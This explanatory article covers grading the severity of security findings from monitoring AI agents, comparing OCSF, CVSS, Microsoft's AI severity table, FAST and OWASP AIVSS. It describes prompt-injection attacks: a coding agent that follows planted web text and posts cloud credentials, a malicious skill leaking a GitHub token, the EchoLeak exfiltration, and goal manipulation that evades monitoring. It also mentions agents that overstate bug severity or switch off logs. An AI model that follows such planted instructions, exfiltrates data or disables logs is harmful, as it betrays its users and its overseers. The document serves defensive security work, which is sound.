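# Grading the severity of security findings from AI agent monitoring

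## What an agent security finding is and what severity means

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a shell, a browser, a database or an e-mail account. Organisations that let agents work on real systems often run software that monitors the agents' runtime telemetry, which is the record of their prompts, tool calls, results, identities and network connections. The software produces findings, which are recorded claims that something in the telemetry is or may be a security problem. A finding becomes an alert when the software sends it to a person or another program for a decision. In larger organisations, alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts triage them by taking a first look and then closing, investigating or escalating each one.

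Most findings carry a grade such as "medium" or "critical". Security teams adopted these grades from the older practices of rating software flaws and sorting intrusion detector output. Strictly, the grade expresses severity, which is how bad the problem is, or would be, if the finding is true. In practice, the grade often also reflects the monitor's confidence in the finding and how soon someone should look at it.

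### One session and its findings

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The agent looks up the error message and fetches a web page that contains a useful answer. Further down, the page also has a paragraph telling AI assistants to attach the local cloud credentials file to a "diagnostic request" and send it to a given address. The agent opens the file and runs a shell command that posts its contents there. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where an agent follows instructions planted in the material it reads. The whole run, from the developer's request to the agent's last action, is one session.

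| Step | Telemetry | Finding a monitor might raise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fetches the page | Tool call, web address, returned text, time | Possible prompt injection in a tool result |
| Agent opens the credentials file | File path, user account, pattern match for a secret key | Agent read a secret |
| Agent posts to the outside address | Shell command and arguments, new process, destination, bytes sent | Connection to an unfamiliar domain |
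| All of these in order | Shared session identifier | Possible theft of credentials |

Any of the first three findings could be innocent. Articles about prompt injection quote examples of it, an agent that deploys software has to read a cloud key, and build tools routinely contact new domains. The sequence is much less likely to be innocent, but a monitor can detect it only by linking the events to one session. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes a detection of this kind at the monitoring company Datadog. It linked a prompt flagged for attempted data theft with sensitive tool output in the same session. Datadog limited it to credentials and some kinds of personal data, because e-mail addresses, for example, turn up in routine work. Even then, responders needed a further event to prove that data had left, such as a network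 request carrying the value to an unauthorised destination. In the invented session, the command's arguments provide that evidence, and an analyst who had only the tool names could not tell whether data had left.

Gaps in the telemetry can hide the worst step. Datadog analysed a malicious skill (a packaged set of instructions) for the coding agent Claude Code and reproduced its behaviour in a controlled test. The skill ran a command that prints the user's GitHub token and sent the result to the attacker during preprocessing, before the skill's text reached the model. The model then refused to run the skill. Anyone grading that session from the model's inputs and outputs would see a successful refusal, even though the attacker already had the token.

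### Severity, confidence, priority and disposition

The analyst who opens the fourth finding in the table has to assign it a severity, a confidence, a priority and a disposition. Severity depends on what the stolen key unlocks. Confidence is how likely the finding is to be true, and it rises once the analyst has read the shell command. Priority is the finding's place in the order of work, which depends on severity, confidence, urgency and how much work it takes to investigate. An agent that is deleting files in a test environment right now may deserve attention before a production key that leaked three weeks ago and has since been revoked, even though the leak was more severe. Disposition is the analyst's final conclusion, such as a true positive or a false positive, which is an alert about something harmless.

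The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open standard for the format of security data, keeps these judgements in separate fields. According to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, version 1.8.0 came out on 16 March 2026 and added a profile for AI workloads that covers the model, its token use and the roles in an exchange. The field definitions have been stable. OCSF's *Data Security Finding* gives them for version 1.7.0, and the wording for severity and confidence is the same in lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a rendering of the development copy of 1.9.0. The levels in the table below come from *Detection Finding*, a reference page for version 1.5.0 by the security-data company Tenzir.

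| Field | Meaning | Levels or examples | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| `severity_id` | Effort and expense needed to manage and resolve the event | Informational, Low, Medium, High, Critical, Fatal | Required |
| `confidence_id` | Accuracy of the rule that created the finding | Low, Medium, High | Recommended |
| `impact_id` | Magnitude of the expected harm | Low, Medium, High, Critical | Optional |
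| `risk_level_id` | "Normalized risk level", with no further definition | Info, Low, Medium, High, Critical | Optional |
| `priority_id` | Relative importance, as a measure of urgency | Low, Medium, High, Critical | Recommended for incidents |
| `disposition_id` | What a security control did | Allowed, Blocked, Quarantined | Recommended for security controls |
| `verdict_id` | What the reviewer concluded | True Positive, False Positive, Benign | Recommended for incidents |

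The schema defines its severity field by the cost of the response, which is not quite severity in the ordinary sense. The field's levels also reflect urgency and breadth. "High" means that someone must act immediately, and "Critical" adds that the scope is broad. The top level, "Fatal", covers errors for which remedial action comes too late, so a queue sorted by this field alone would start with the cases where analysts can do the least. `impact_id` is a better field for recording how bad the problem is if the finding is true, but an exporting product may leave it empty.

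The schema defines the priority field as a measure of urgency but describes its levels in terms of outages, from a procedure with a workaround up to a complete network interruption. A stolen key doesn't cause an outage, so a team that followed the descriptions exactly would have no level for the credential theft in the invented session and would need its own rule.

The term "disposition" is easy to map wrongly between systems. An analyst's disposition belongs in `verdict_id`, because `disposition_id` records the action taken by a control such as a firewall or a guardrail. If a guardrail stops the posting command, the disposition is "Blocked" whether the command was theft or a legitimate upload, and only the verdict distinguishes the two. The `vendor_attributes` object lets a team keep the vendor's original severity beside its own revised one. Comparing the two over several months would show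 how often the team changed the product's rating.

Of these grades, the schema requires only severity, so a product can comply while merging the others into it. Some products do better. Cisco's *XDR Detection Findings*, the export format of a detection product, has separate core fields for severity and confidence. It also leaves the receiving team to match each finding with the activities behind it, which is most of the work for an agent session.

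### Flaws, actions and incidents

A grade also depends on whether it describes a flaw, an action or an incident. A flaw is a weakness that could allow harm, an action is something the agent is doing, and an incident is something that has happened. OCSF has a finding class that roughly suits each, which lmodel lists as Vulnerability Finding, Detection Finding and Incident Finding.

The coding session can produce all of them. Before it starts, the company may already know that its agents follow instructions in web pages and can read credential files. That is a flaw, and the person who grades it estimates the worst plausible result and how easily an attacker could reach it. During the session, the agent writes the command to post the key, and a monitor has perhaps a second to stop it. The monitor can read the command and the destination but probably cannot determine whether the key still works.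 Afterwards, the grader has to establish, possibly from cloud logs, whether anyone used the key and on what.

An incident and the flaw behind it can have different grades. If the key had expired, the incident is minor, but the flaw is as serious as it was in the morning. Levine and colleagues describe a real case from March 2026, when attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that relays requests between applications and model providers. An inventory of each agent's components would first have shown which applications depended on those versions, and teams could then have investigated whether the malicious code had run. Dependence on a malicious version is a reason to investigate, but it is an incident only if the code ran. If a team had graded both "critical", its analysts could not have used the grades to decide where to start.

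Products blur the boundary further by using each other's output as input. OCSF contributors explain in a discussion of the schema's design that they avoid the word "alert" because one product's alert may be another product's event. They add that the Detection Finding class suits conclusions drawn from many events and does not directly describe the single activity that signalled a detection. Agent monitoring has both layers. A guardrail may flag one tool call as "high", and a program that watches whole sessions may treat that flag as one of twenty clues. If the second program copies the highest grade it receives, a session of unusual but harmless actions will look like an attack.

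### CVSS and the harm to connected systems

Software flaws have the most settled severity scale. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) sorts the scores into bands: low from 0.1 to 3.9, medium from 4.0 to 6.9, high from 7.0 to 8.9, and critical from 9.0 to 10.0. CVSS version 2 had no critical band, so its "high" ran from 7.0 to 10.0.

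Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the metrics behind the basic number in CVSS 4.0. Five describe exploitability, or how easily an attacker can bring the harm about:

- where the attacker must be, from anywhere on the network to physically present;
- how complex the attack is;
- whether it needs special conditions in the target;
- what privileges the attacker must already hold;
- whether a user has to take part.

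The other six metrics describe impact by rating the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for subsequent systems. The vulnerable system is the software that contains the flaw, and subsequent systems are anything else harmed through it. Earlier versions covered harm beyond the vulnerable system with a single metric called Scope, which recorded only whether the harm crossed a boundary. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the removal of Scope among the changes.

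The split is useful for agents. In the coding session, the flaw is in the agent, which follows instructions in text it should only read. The agent program keeps running and loses nothing of value, but the cloud account that the key unlocks may lose everything. Someone who scored only the vulnerable system would rate the flaw as mild. The subsequent-system metrics let the scorer include the harm to the cloud account, if the scorer knows the account is there.

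FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the Base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The Base score reflects a flaw's intrinsic characteristics and leaves out current threats and the environment in which the system runs, which the Threat and Environmental metrics add. FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, lists existing security controls and the system's importance within the organisation among the environmental considerations. A fourth group, Supplemental, adds context without changing the score. If a team leaves Threat and Environmental blank, default values still produce a complete score, so readers need the label to tell which metrics the team used. CVSS-B marks a score from Base metrics alone, and CVSS-BTE marks one that uses all three groups. The scorer often lacks the information needed for the Environmental metrics.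 For example, a vendor who publishes a CVSS-B for an agent product cannot know which databases each customer will connect to it.

Missing information also raises scores. When a vendor announces a flaw but withholds the details, NVD's analysts assume the worst case, and a flaw with no details at all gets 10.0. This practice is defensible for a catalogue of flaws, but incomplete telemetry is common in agent monitoring, and the same practice there would fill the critical band with the sessions with the least data.

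### Why agents strain the older practice

An agent is usually authorized to be on a system and works with valid credentials, whereas much of intrusion detection looks for people who are not authorized. Levine and colleagues note that a downstream service may record that an engineer's token was used to read customer data, but not whether the engineer or an agent made the request. Datadog's researchers also found that configuration files in a project could make coding agents run code from the repository before the developer had typed a prompt, so the logs might list actions under the name of a developer who had done nothing. Levine and colleagues propose recording who started the work, which agent asked for the action and which identity the receiving service authenticated.

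The agent's valid credentials also affect the grading. The CVSS metric for required privileges measures what privileges an attacker needs before the attack. The attacker who wrote the poisoned web page needed none, because the agent already had its own. Severity depends instead on the agent's privilege, meaning what its identity and credentials allow it to read, change or delete, and on its blast radius, meaning everything that could be harmed through that access.

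Some harm involves no attacker. An agent told to clear out old test data may delete a production table because the names are similar. CVSS exploitability metrics don't apply, because nobody exploited anything. The OCSF fields also fit awkwardly. The schema describes a low-confidence rule as one that may report things that are not malicious, but this deletion is real and harmful without being malicious. The "Disregard" verdict covers incidents that are unimportant or that were "an error or accident", so an analyst who followed that wording could close the loss of a production table under the same code as a typing mistake.

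The same susceptibility to planted text matters more in an agent that can change systems than in one that can only summarise them. In OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), Ian Molloy of IBM and Sarah Novotny call the potential consequences "much more severe" once models can act through tools. The press release gives no measurements to support this judgement, but Datadog's practice was consistent with it. Its teams first put guardrails on chat agents that took input from customers and could act on users' behalf. They treated models that only score stored conversations separately, because planted text might skew such a model's score but the model had no tools to misuse. They also held that an agent reading public documentation needs lighter controls than one that changes infrastructure or sends data to an outside service.

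That comparison should include sending data out, because "read-only" can mislead. The agent in the coding session gave away the cloud account by reading one file and making a network request, without changing any files. The CVSS Base score has no metric for an agent's autonomy or range of tools. OWASP, a software security foundation, has tried to fill that gap with a formula that raises CVSS scores for agents.

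### The base rate

Even a well-defined severity grade is of limited use if nearly every alert that carries it is false, which can easily happen with agents. Suppose an organisation runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, 10 of them bad, and its monitor catches 95% of the bad sessions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. Each day it will flag about 9.5 bad sessions and 1,000 good ones (1% of 99,990). Precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 9.5 divided by roughly 1,009, or about 0.9%.

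In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are bad, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

Because *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. A perfect detection rate would lift precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. A lower false alarm rate does far more:

| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
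|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | about 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

This argument predates AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson showed that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. In an earlier version, Axelsson (1999) wrote that a detector needs a false alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 (the last row of the table) and acknowledged that this might be unattainable.

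The schema's confidence field describes the accuracy of the rule, which is a weakness when bad sessions are rare. The author of a rule that correctly classifies 95% of bad sessions and 99% of good ones might well mark it "High", but by the same arithmetic, a single alert from it is more than 99% likely to be false. Confidence in a finding has to account for how rare bad sessions are, which the rule's author seldom knows for each customer.

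At five minutes an alert, analysts would need 84 hours a day to review the 1,009 alerts in the first row of the table, on top of the alerts that a SOC already receives from laptops, mail and cloud accounts. A review budget is the number of alerts that reviewers can check, or the minutes they can spend, in a given period, and few teams have one that large. Sorting by severity helps only if the grades differ. If the rule marks every suspected credential theft "critical", all 1,009 alerts get the same grade.

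The number of false alarms also depends on whether the monitor judges whole sessions or single tool calls. The example gives each session one verdict. A monitor that judged every tool call separately, at the same 1% rate and with 50 calls in a session, would raise at least one false alarm in about 39% of good sessions if the errors were independent. Requiring two signals before flagging a session reduces false alarms. If an injection detector and a secret-access detector each had the rates in the example and their errors were independent, the pair would catch about 9 of the 10 bad sessions and falsely flag about 10 good ones, for a precision near 47%. The errors of real detectors are not independent. For example, a developer who asks an agent to test the company's own defences against prompt injection will set off both detectors.

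## Microsoft's severity table for vulnerabilities in AI systems

Microsoft publishes a table for grading flaws in its own AI products, whereas CVSS calculates a score. The grader finds the type of flaw, picks the matching outcome, and reads off the severity, which is Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, treats the table as a guideline and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

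The table sorts vulnerabilities into three groups. Inference manipulation changes how a model handles a single request without changing the model. Model manipulation tampers with training. Inferential information disclosure uses a model's answers to work out something secret, such as what was in its training data.

### Prompt injection

Microsoft grades a prompt injection flaw Critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data, or to perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click at least once, the grade is Important. If the attacker can only influence or manipulate the output, the table lists the flaw as a "Content-related issue" instead of giving it a severity level, and Microsoft assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles. The same outcomes and grades apply to input perturbation, where an attacker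 alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model produces a wrong output.

The wording of the planted text therefore doesn't affect the grade. An instruction that makes an assistant praise a bad restaurant gets no severity at all, while one that makes it forward a mailbox is Critical or Important. The prompt injection rows have no Moderate or Low grade. The grades in these rows also don't depend on how sensitive the data is. On a literal reading, the zero-click theft of a colleague's lunch calendar gets the same grade as the zero-click theft of a merger plan.

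### Grades that depend on the data

Elsewhere in the table, the sensitivity of the data determines the grade. Microsoft takes its data classes from a companion table for online services, which defines Highly Confidential data as data whose disclosure, modification or destruction would cause significant harm to the business, its shareholders, partners or customers. For Confidential data, the harm would be moderate. General data is business data not meant for the public, and Public data is business data that is meant for the public.

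| What the attacker can work out or extract | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Unknown attributes of a training record (attribute inference) | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A close copy of a training record (reconstruction) | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Facts about the training set as a whole (property inference) | Moderate | Low | Low |
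| A working copy of the model (model stealing) | Critical | Important | Low |
| Another user's input (input extraction) | Important | Low | Low |
| The system prompt (prompt extraction) | Not in scope | Not in scope | Not in scope |

These grades apply only if the attacker can infer the information confidently enough for it to be useful. The system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives the model, is the exception to the rule about data classes. Getting a model to reveal it does not count as a vulnerability, whatever the prompt contains.

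This table is quick to use, but the grader has to choose the right row first, and some rows overlap. Suppose an attacker's crafted text makes an assistant reveal what another user typed, and that user did nothing to help the attack. The flaw is Important at most if graded as input extraction but Critical if graded as prompt injection that takes another user's data, and the table has no rule for choosing between them.

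The AI table also merges the top two data classes, giving them the same grade in every row where data class matters. This loses a distinction made in the companion table, where a missing access control is Critical if it exposes another customer's sensitive data but Important if it lets an unprivileged user see data intended for privileged users.

The severity of model manipulation depends on whom it affects. Poisoning a model is Critical if other people see the model's output or its decisions affect them, and Low if the poisoning affects only the attacker.

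### From 2019 to the present table

Microsoft's first guidance on this subject was a supplement by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) to the company's "bug bar", its guide for triaging ordinary security flaws. The supplement describes nine kinds of threat to machine learning systems, including data poisoning, model stealing and attacks on the supply chain of ready-made models. Its current version relies on the MSRC table for severity levels. The supplement builds on a taxonomy of both deliberate attacks and accidental failures but covers only malicious behaviour, as do the later tables.

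On 8 August 2023, MSRC announced the severity classification in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the three groups and used the term "command injection" for what the present table calls prompt injection. MSRC chose the term to make clear that getting text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Severity was higher if other users saw the manipulated response or if it was used in decisions about them, and a response shown only to the attacker was out of scope.

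The current table instead bases severity on whether data was exfiltrated or the model took a privileged action. These criteria better suit an assistant that can search a mailbox and act on the results, since the worst outcome may be one that no user sees. Extracting a system prompt is also now out of scope in every case, whereas in 2023 its severity depended on how sensitive the prompt was. Poisoning that affects only the attacker has moved from out of scope to Low.

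### EchoLeak, graded by the table and by CVSS

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a user's e-mail and documents. An attacker could use the flaw to obtain sensitive information from Copilot without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft said that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected (Fortune, 2025).

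Under the table, EchoLeak is Critical because its type is prompt injection, its outcome is the theft of another user's data, and it requires no user interaction. Microsoft also classified it as Critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

The flaw's CVSS scores showed less agreement. Its entry in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two scores under version 3.1, one from Microsoft and one from NVD.

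| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack over the network, low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Exploitability subscore | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact subscore | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Base score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

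Both scorers agreed on how easy the attack was and how much confidential data it exposed. They disagreed about whether the harm reached another system, which CVSS calls Scope, and whether the attacker could also alter anything. In CVSS 3.1, the base score for an unchanged scope is the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, here 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5. For a changed scope, the impact subscore is calculated with a different formula, and the sum is multiplied by 1.08 and rounded up, so 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) gives 9.3.

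Starting from NVD's score, changing only the scope would give 8.6, and adding only a low loss of integrity would give 8.2. Both scores are below the critical band, so Microsoft needed both changes to rate the flaw critical. The scope change depends on whether an assistant and the mailbox it reads count as one system or two, so a choice of definition helped move the flaw into the critical band. Scorers who use CVSS 4.0 face the same question when they decide where the vulnerable system ends.

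The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency avoided the problem by answering separate questions. Three days after publication, it recorded that it knew of no exploitation, that an attacker could automate the attack, and that the technical impact was total. A team could use those answers to decide what to do first without settling whether the flaw scored 7.5 or 9.3.

### Where Microsoft departs from its own table

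Microsoft's rating of a Copilot flaw from June 2026 is harder to reconcile with the table. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that a single click could have let an attacker take e-mails, calendar details and indexed files. The table rates data theft that requires a click as Important. Microsoft's entry for the flaw (CVE-2026-42824), *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates it Critical, even though its CVSS vector lists user interaction as required.

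Microsoft gave that flaw a CVSS score of only 6.5, in the medium band, while NVD this time scored it higher, at 7.5. Microsoft's vector would also give 7.5 if the attack required no user interaction, but The Hacker News does not explain how NVD arrived at its score.

Microsoft did follow the table's pattern for another Copilot flaw, from March 2026, which, like the June flaw, disclosed information and required the user to take part. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists the March flaw as Important for Copilot's Android and iOS apps. Its temporal score, which is the CVSS score adjusted for the state of exploit code and fixes, was 6.2, while the June flaw's was 5.7. The June flaw received the higher label despite its lower score, so a team that imports Microsoft's ratings can't safely assume that it can convert labels to CVSS bands or bands to labels.

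The published cases also don't show how often MSRC uses each level. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. It did not promise to do so for less severe flaws. A Moderate flaw in Copilot that Microsoft fixes on its own servers may therefore never be published, and a count of published Copilot flaws would make the product's typical flaw look more severe than it is.

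### Using the table for runtime findings

Microsoft wrote the table for reported vulnerabilities. A monitor's finding is a claim about one session, but parts of the table are still useful for grading it.

Outcome is the most useful basis for grading. In the invented coding session, a monitor could raise one finding when the agent read the poisoned page and another when it posted the cloud key. Under outcome grading, the planted paragraph gets no severity until it leads to something. Posting the key is Critical, because the attacker took another user's data without the developer clicking on anything. A team that graded this way would remove many prompt injection findings from the top of its queue. It would still need to keep the ungraded findings somewhere, since they can explain how a later theft began.

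Data classification can also be used to grade findings from agent monitoring if the monitor has access to it. A company that already labels its files could include the label in each finding, so that sending out a public brochure would rank as less severe than sending out a payroll file. For credentials, the file's label is not enough, because the harm depends on what the credential gives access to.

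User interaction should count towards the grade of a flaw but not the grade of an incident. Each step a victim has to take makes a successful attack on a flaw less likely. Once an incident has happened, the harm from a stolen payroll file is the same whether or not the user clicked anything. If a developer approved an agent's command without reading it, a grader could call that approval user interaction, but it would be a poor reason to lower the severity.

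Microsoft's table does not take into account how much privilege the agent has. The prompt injection rows mention "privileged actions" but do not rank them, so resetting one user's password and deleting a company's backups get the same grade. The companion table for online services does distinguish some levels of privilege. It rates a flaw Critical if an attacker can, without the victim's help, sign in as another highly privileged user or cross from one customer's part of the cloud into another's. It rates a flaw Important if an attacker who has already signed in can gain more privilege within the same customer's part. However, those rows measure what the attacker gains through the flaw, so they do not account for far-reaching privileges the agent may already have.

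The table also has no field for confidence. MSRC can investigate a reported flaw before rating it, whereas most alerts from a monitor are likely to be false, for the reasons given in the base-rate calculation. Microsoft mentions confidence under inferential disclosure, but this is the attacker's confidence in what they have inferred, so mapping it to a monitor's confidence field would be a mistake.

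Finally, the table doesn't cover harm without an attacker, such as an agent mistakenly deleting a production database table. One rule in the companion table, which rates any unauthorised modification or bypass of certain logs as Important, might cover a related case. An agent that switched off one of those logs to make a script run faster would fit that wording, whatever its reason.

### FAST and grading by demonstrated access

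Microsoft's table grades a flaw by what it "allows" an attacker to do. Anderson (2026) proposes in *FAST* (Framework for Autonomous Severity and Triage) that the grade should instead depend on what someone has shown the flaw does. *FAST* is mainly about AI agents that hunt for bugs in other people's systems and report them for a reward. Anderson claims that these agents systematically overstate severity, calling medium flaws critical and submitting suspicions as vulnerabilities, and blames theoretical scoring systems such as CVSS.

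The document has little formal standing. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the series kept by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Anderson alone submitted it in August 2026 as an informational document, calls it a proposal, and invites comments. It expires on 7 February 2027.

Under FAST, the agent works down a list of questions and stops at the first "yes". In shortened form, the list runs as follows.

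| What the exploit has been shown to do | Grade |
|---|---|
| Run arbitrary commands on the target's infrastructure | Critical |
| Read customers' personal data, credentials, financial data or employee data at scale | Critical |
| Take over any user's account with no click | Critical |
| Take over an account with one click, or read a limited set of sensitive data | High |
| Expose a credential that nobody has yet used, or change non-sensitive records | Medium |
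| Reveal error details or a software version | Low |
| Nothing beyond a scanner's output or a suspicion | Not reportable |

If two neighbouring levels both seem possible, the agent must choose the lower one. When flaws combine, the grade depends on the final demonstrated result. A leaked credential alone is Medium, but it becomes High if the reporter uses it to reach non-sensitive data and Critical if they use it to retrieve customers' personal data. Before reporting anything, the agent must also pass six checks, including whether a reviewer could reproduce the problem in under two minutes.

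Anderson derived these rules from several years of one researcher's reports and companies' decisions on them. About a third of the rejected reports contained no reproducible request and response, and missing proof correlated with rejection more strongly than any other single factor. Anderson chooses the lower level in doubtful cases because reviewers used language about downgrading or rejection much more often than language about upgrading. The draft gives such ratios without the number of reports behind them, and Anderson acknowledges that one person's choice of targets and style of testing bias the sample. Using payment as the measure of truth is also a problem, because a company that pays more for a critical flaw than for a high one has a reason to prefer "high". Some of the downgrades may therefore reflect budgets rather than severity.

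*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence that models overstate severity. The researchers tested eight language models on 240 bug reports whose CVSS metrics the vendors had validated. The models overestimated severity far more often than they underestimated it, and they almost never recognised a low-severity flaw. The researchers tried four prompting methods and fine-tuning.

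This supports Anderson's observation more than his explanation. Feng and colleagues measured errors against correct CVSS ratings, so they counted failures to apply CVSS properly. They suspect that the models follow the reporter's account of the damage when it differs from a metric's formal definition. If they are right, replacing CVSS with a list of questions would help only if the questions were harder to misread than the metrics.

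FAST's own rules can be misread. A credential leak with no demonstrated access is Medium in the list of questions, but in the draft's table of combined flaws, an unused token found in a web page's script is a suspicion that the agent must not report. An agent that found a live key in such a script could justify rating it Medium or not reporting it.

Anderson excludes flaws in agents themselves from the draft, so using it to grade a monitor's findings would go beyond its purpose. In the coding session, the agent's posting of the cloud key is Critical under Microsoft's table but Medium under FAST, because nobody has yet shown that the key gives access to anything. The FAST grade would rise to Critical once cloud logs showed the attacker reading customer records in bulk.

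A bug hunter loses little by waiting for proof, since the flaw will probably still be there later. But a security team dealing with a stolen key has to revoke it before the attacker uses it, and by the time the finding qualified for the higher grade under FAST, it would be too late. The team could still use FAST's evidence requirement by recording the session's proven results in one field and the worst plausible result in another.

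## OWASP's scoring formula for AI agent vulnerabilities

OWASP proposes the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. An assessor starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the affected agent can do. The same flaw therefore scores higher in an agent that runs commands on production servers than in an assistant that only answers questions.

Huang (2026), one of the project's leaders, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It appears to be the latest version, and OWASP says it incorporates more than 1,000 public comments on the previous release, version 0.5. Version 0.8 also contains a catalogue of ten core risks for agents, such as tool misuse and identity impersonation, with a scored example for each. The security company Spektion warns readers not to confuse this catalogue with OWASP's newer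 Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

### The ten factors and the formula

The assessor first needs a base score from CVSS 4.0. OWASP rules out scores from version 3.1, mainly because the two versions record harm to connected systems differently. Both published scores for EchoLeak, for example, use version 3.1, so the assessor would have to rescore the flaw under version 4.0 before applying AIVSS.

The assessor then rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shortens OWASP's definitions.

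| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within a tight allowlist | Broad, powerful tools such as cloud administration |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for search and questions | Natural-language prompts drive planning and tool use |
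| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full trace of its decisions | Partial logs | No way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory across sessions |
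| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited switching, such as one identity per tool | Takes on roles or crosses between customers' accounts |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or generate and run code |

Two more inputs account for known exploits and existing controls. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 if controls are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are incomplete or untested, and 0.67 if the organisation has validated them and can enforce them consistently. An assessor with no better information uses 0.97 for the threat multiplier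 and 1.00 for the mitigation factor.

The formula combines these inputs as follows:

AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *ThM*) × *M*

Here *B* is the CVSS base score, *F* is the sum of the ten factors, *ThM* is the threat multiplier and *M* is the mitigation factor. The term 10 − *B* is the gap between the base score and the top of the scale. The factors and the threat multiplier determine how much of that gap is added to the base score, and OWASP calls the added amount the uplift. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns a severity using the same bands as CVSS.

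OWASP justifies the uplift with the example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into an input. The flaw might score 8.0 in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP considers it critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and e-mail them to a competitor. With the default values, the agent's score becomes critical once the factor sum reaches 5.0, because 8.0 + 2.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 is 8.97, which rounds to 9.0.

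Version 0.5, which some researchers still use, averages the CVSS score and the factor sum and then applies the multipliers. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, uses this method. In one of its calculations, a CVSS score of 8.9 becomes an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies a factor sum of about 4. Averaging thus lowered a severe flaw's score because the agent had modest powers. Version 0.8 would give the same inputs 9.3, moving the flaw from Medium to Critical. Comparing AIVSS scores from different reports therefore requires checking which version each one used.

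### Tool misuse and goal manipulation worked in full

In OWASP's tool misuse example, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent that is open to the internet. The agent then uses its internal code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The attacker needs no privileges, and both the agent's own system and the systems connected to it suffer a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The CVSS base score is 9.4. OWASP rates persistence and self-modification at 0.5 each and the other eight factors at 1 each, for a sum of 9.0.

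(10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52

9.4 + 0.52 = 9.92, which rounds to 9.9

In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant, without setting off the monitoring, until it gives inaccurate answers. The attack is difficult and the losses are low, so the CVSS base score is 2.1. OWASP rates language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification at 1, autonomy at 0.5, and tools, identity and multi-agent at 0. These ratings add up to 6.5.

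(10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The first flaw was already Critical and remains Critical. The second rises from Low to High, and the uplift accounts for more than two thirds of its final score.

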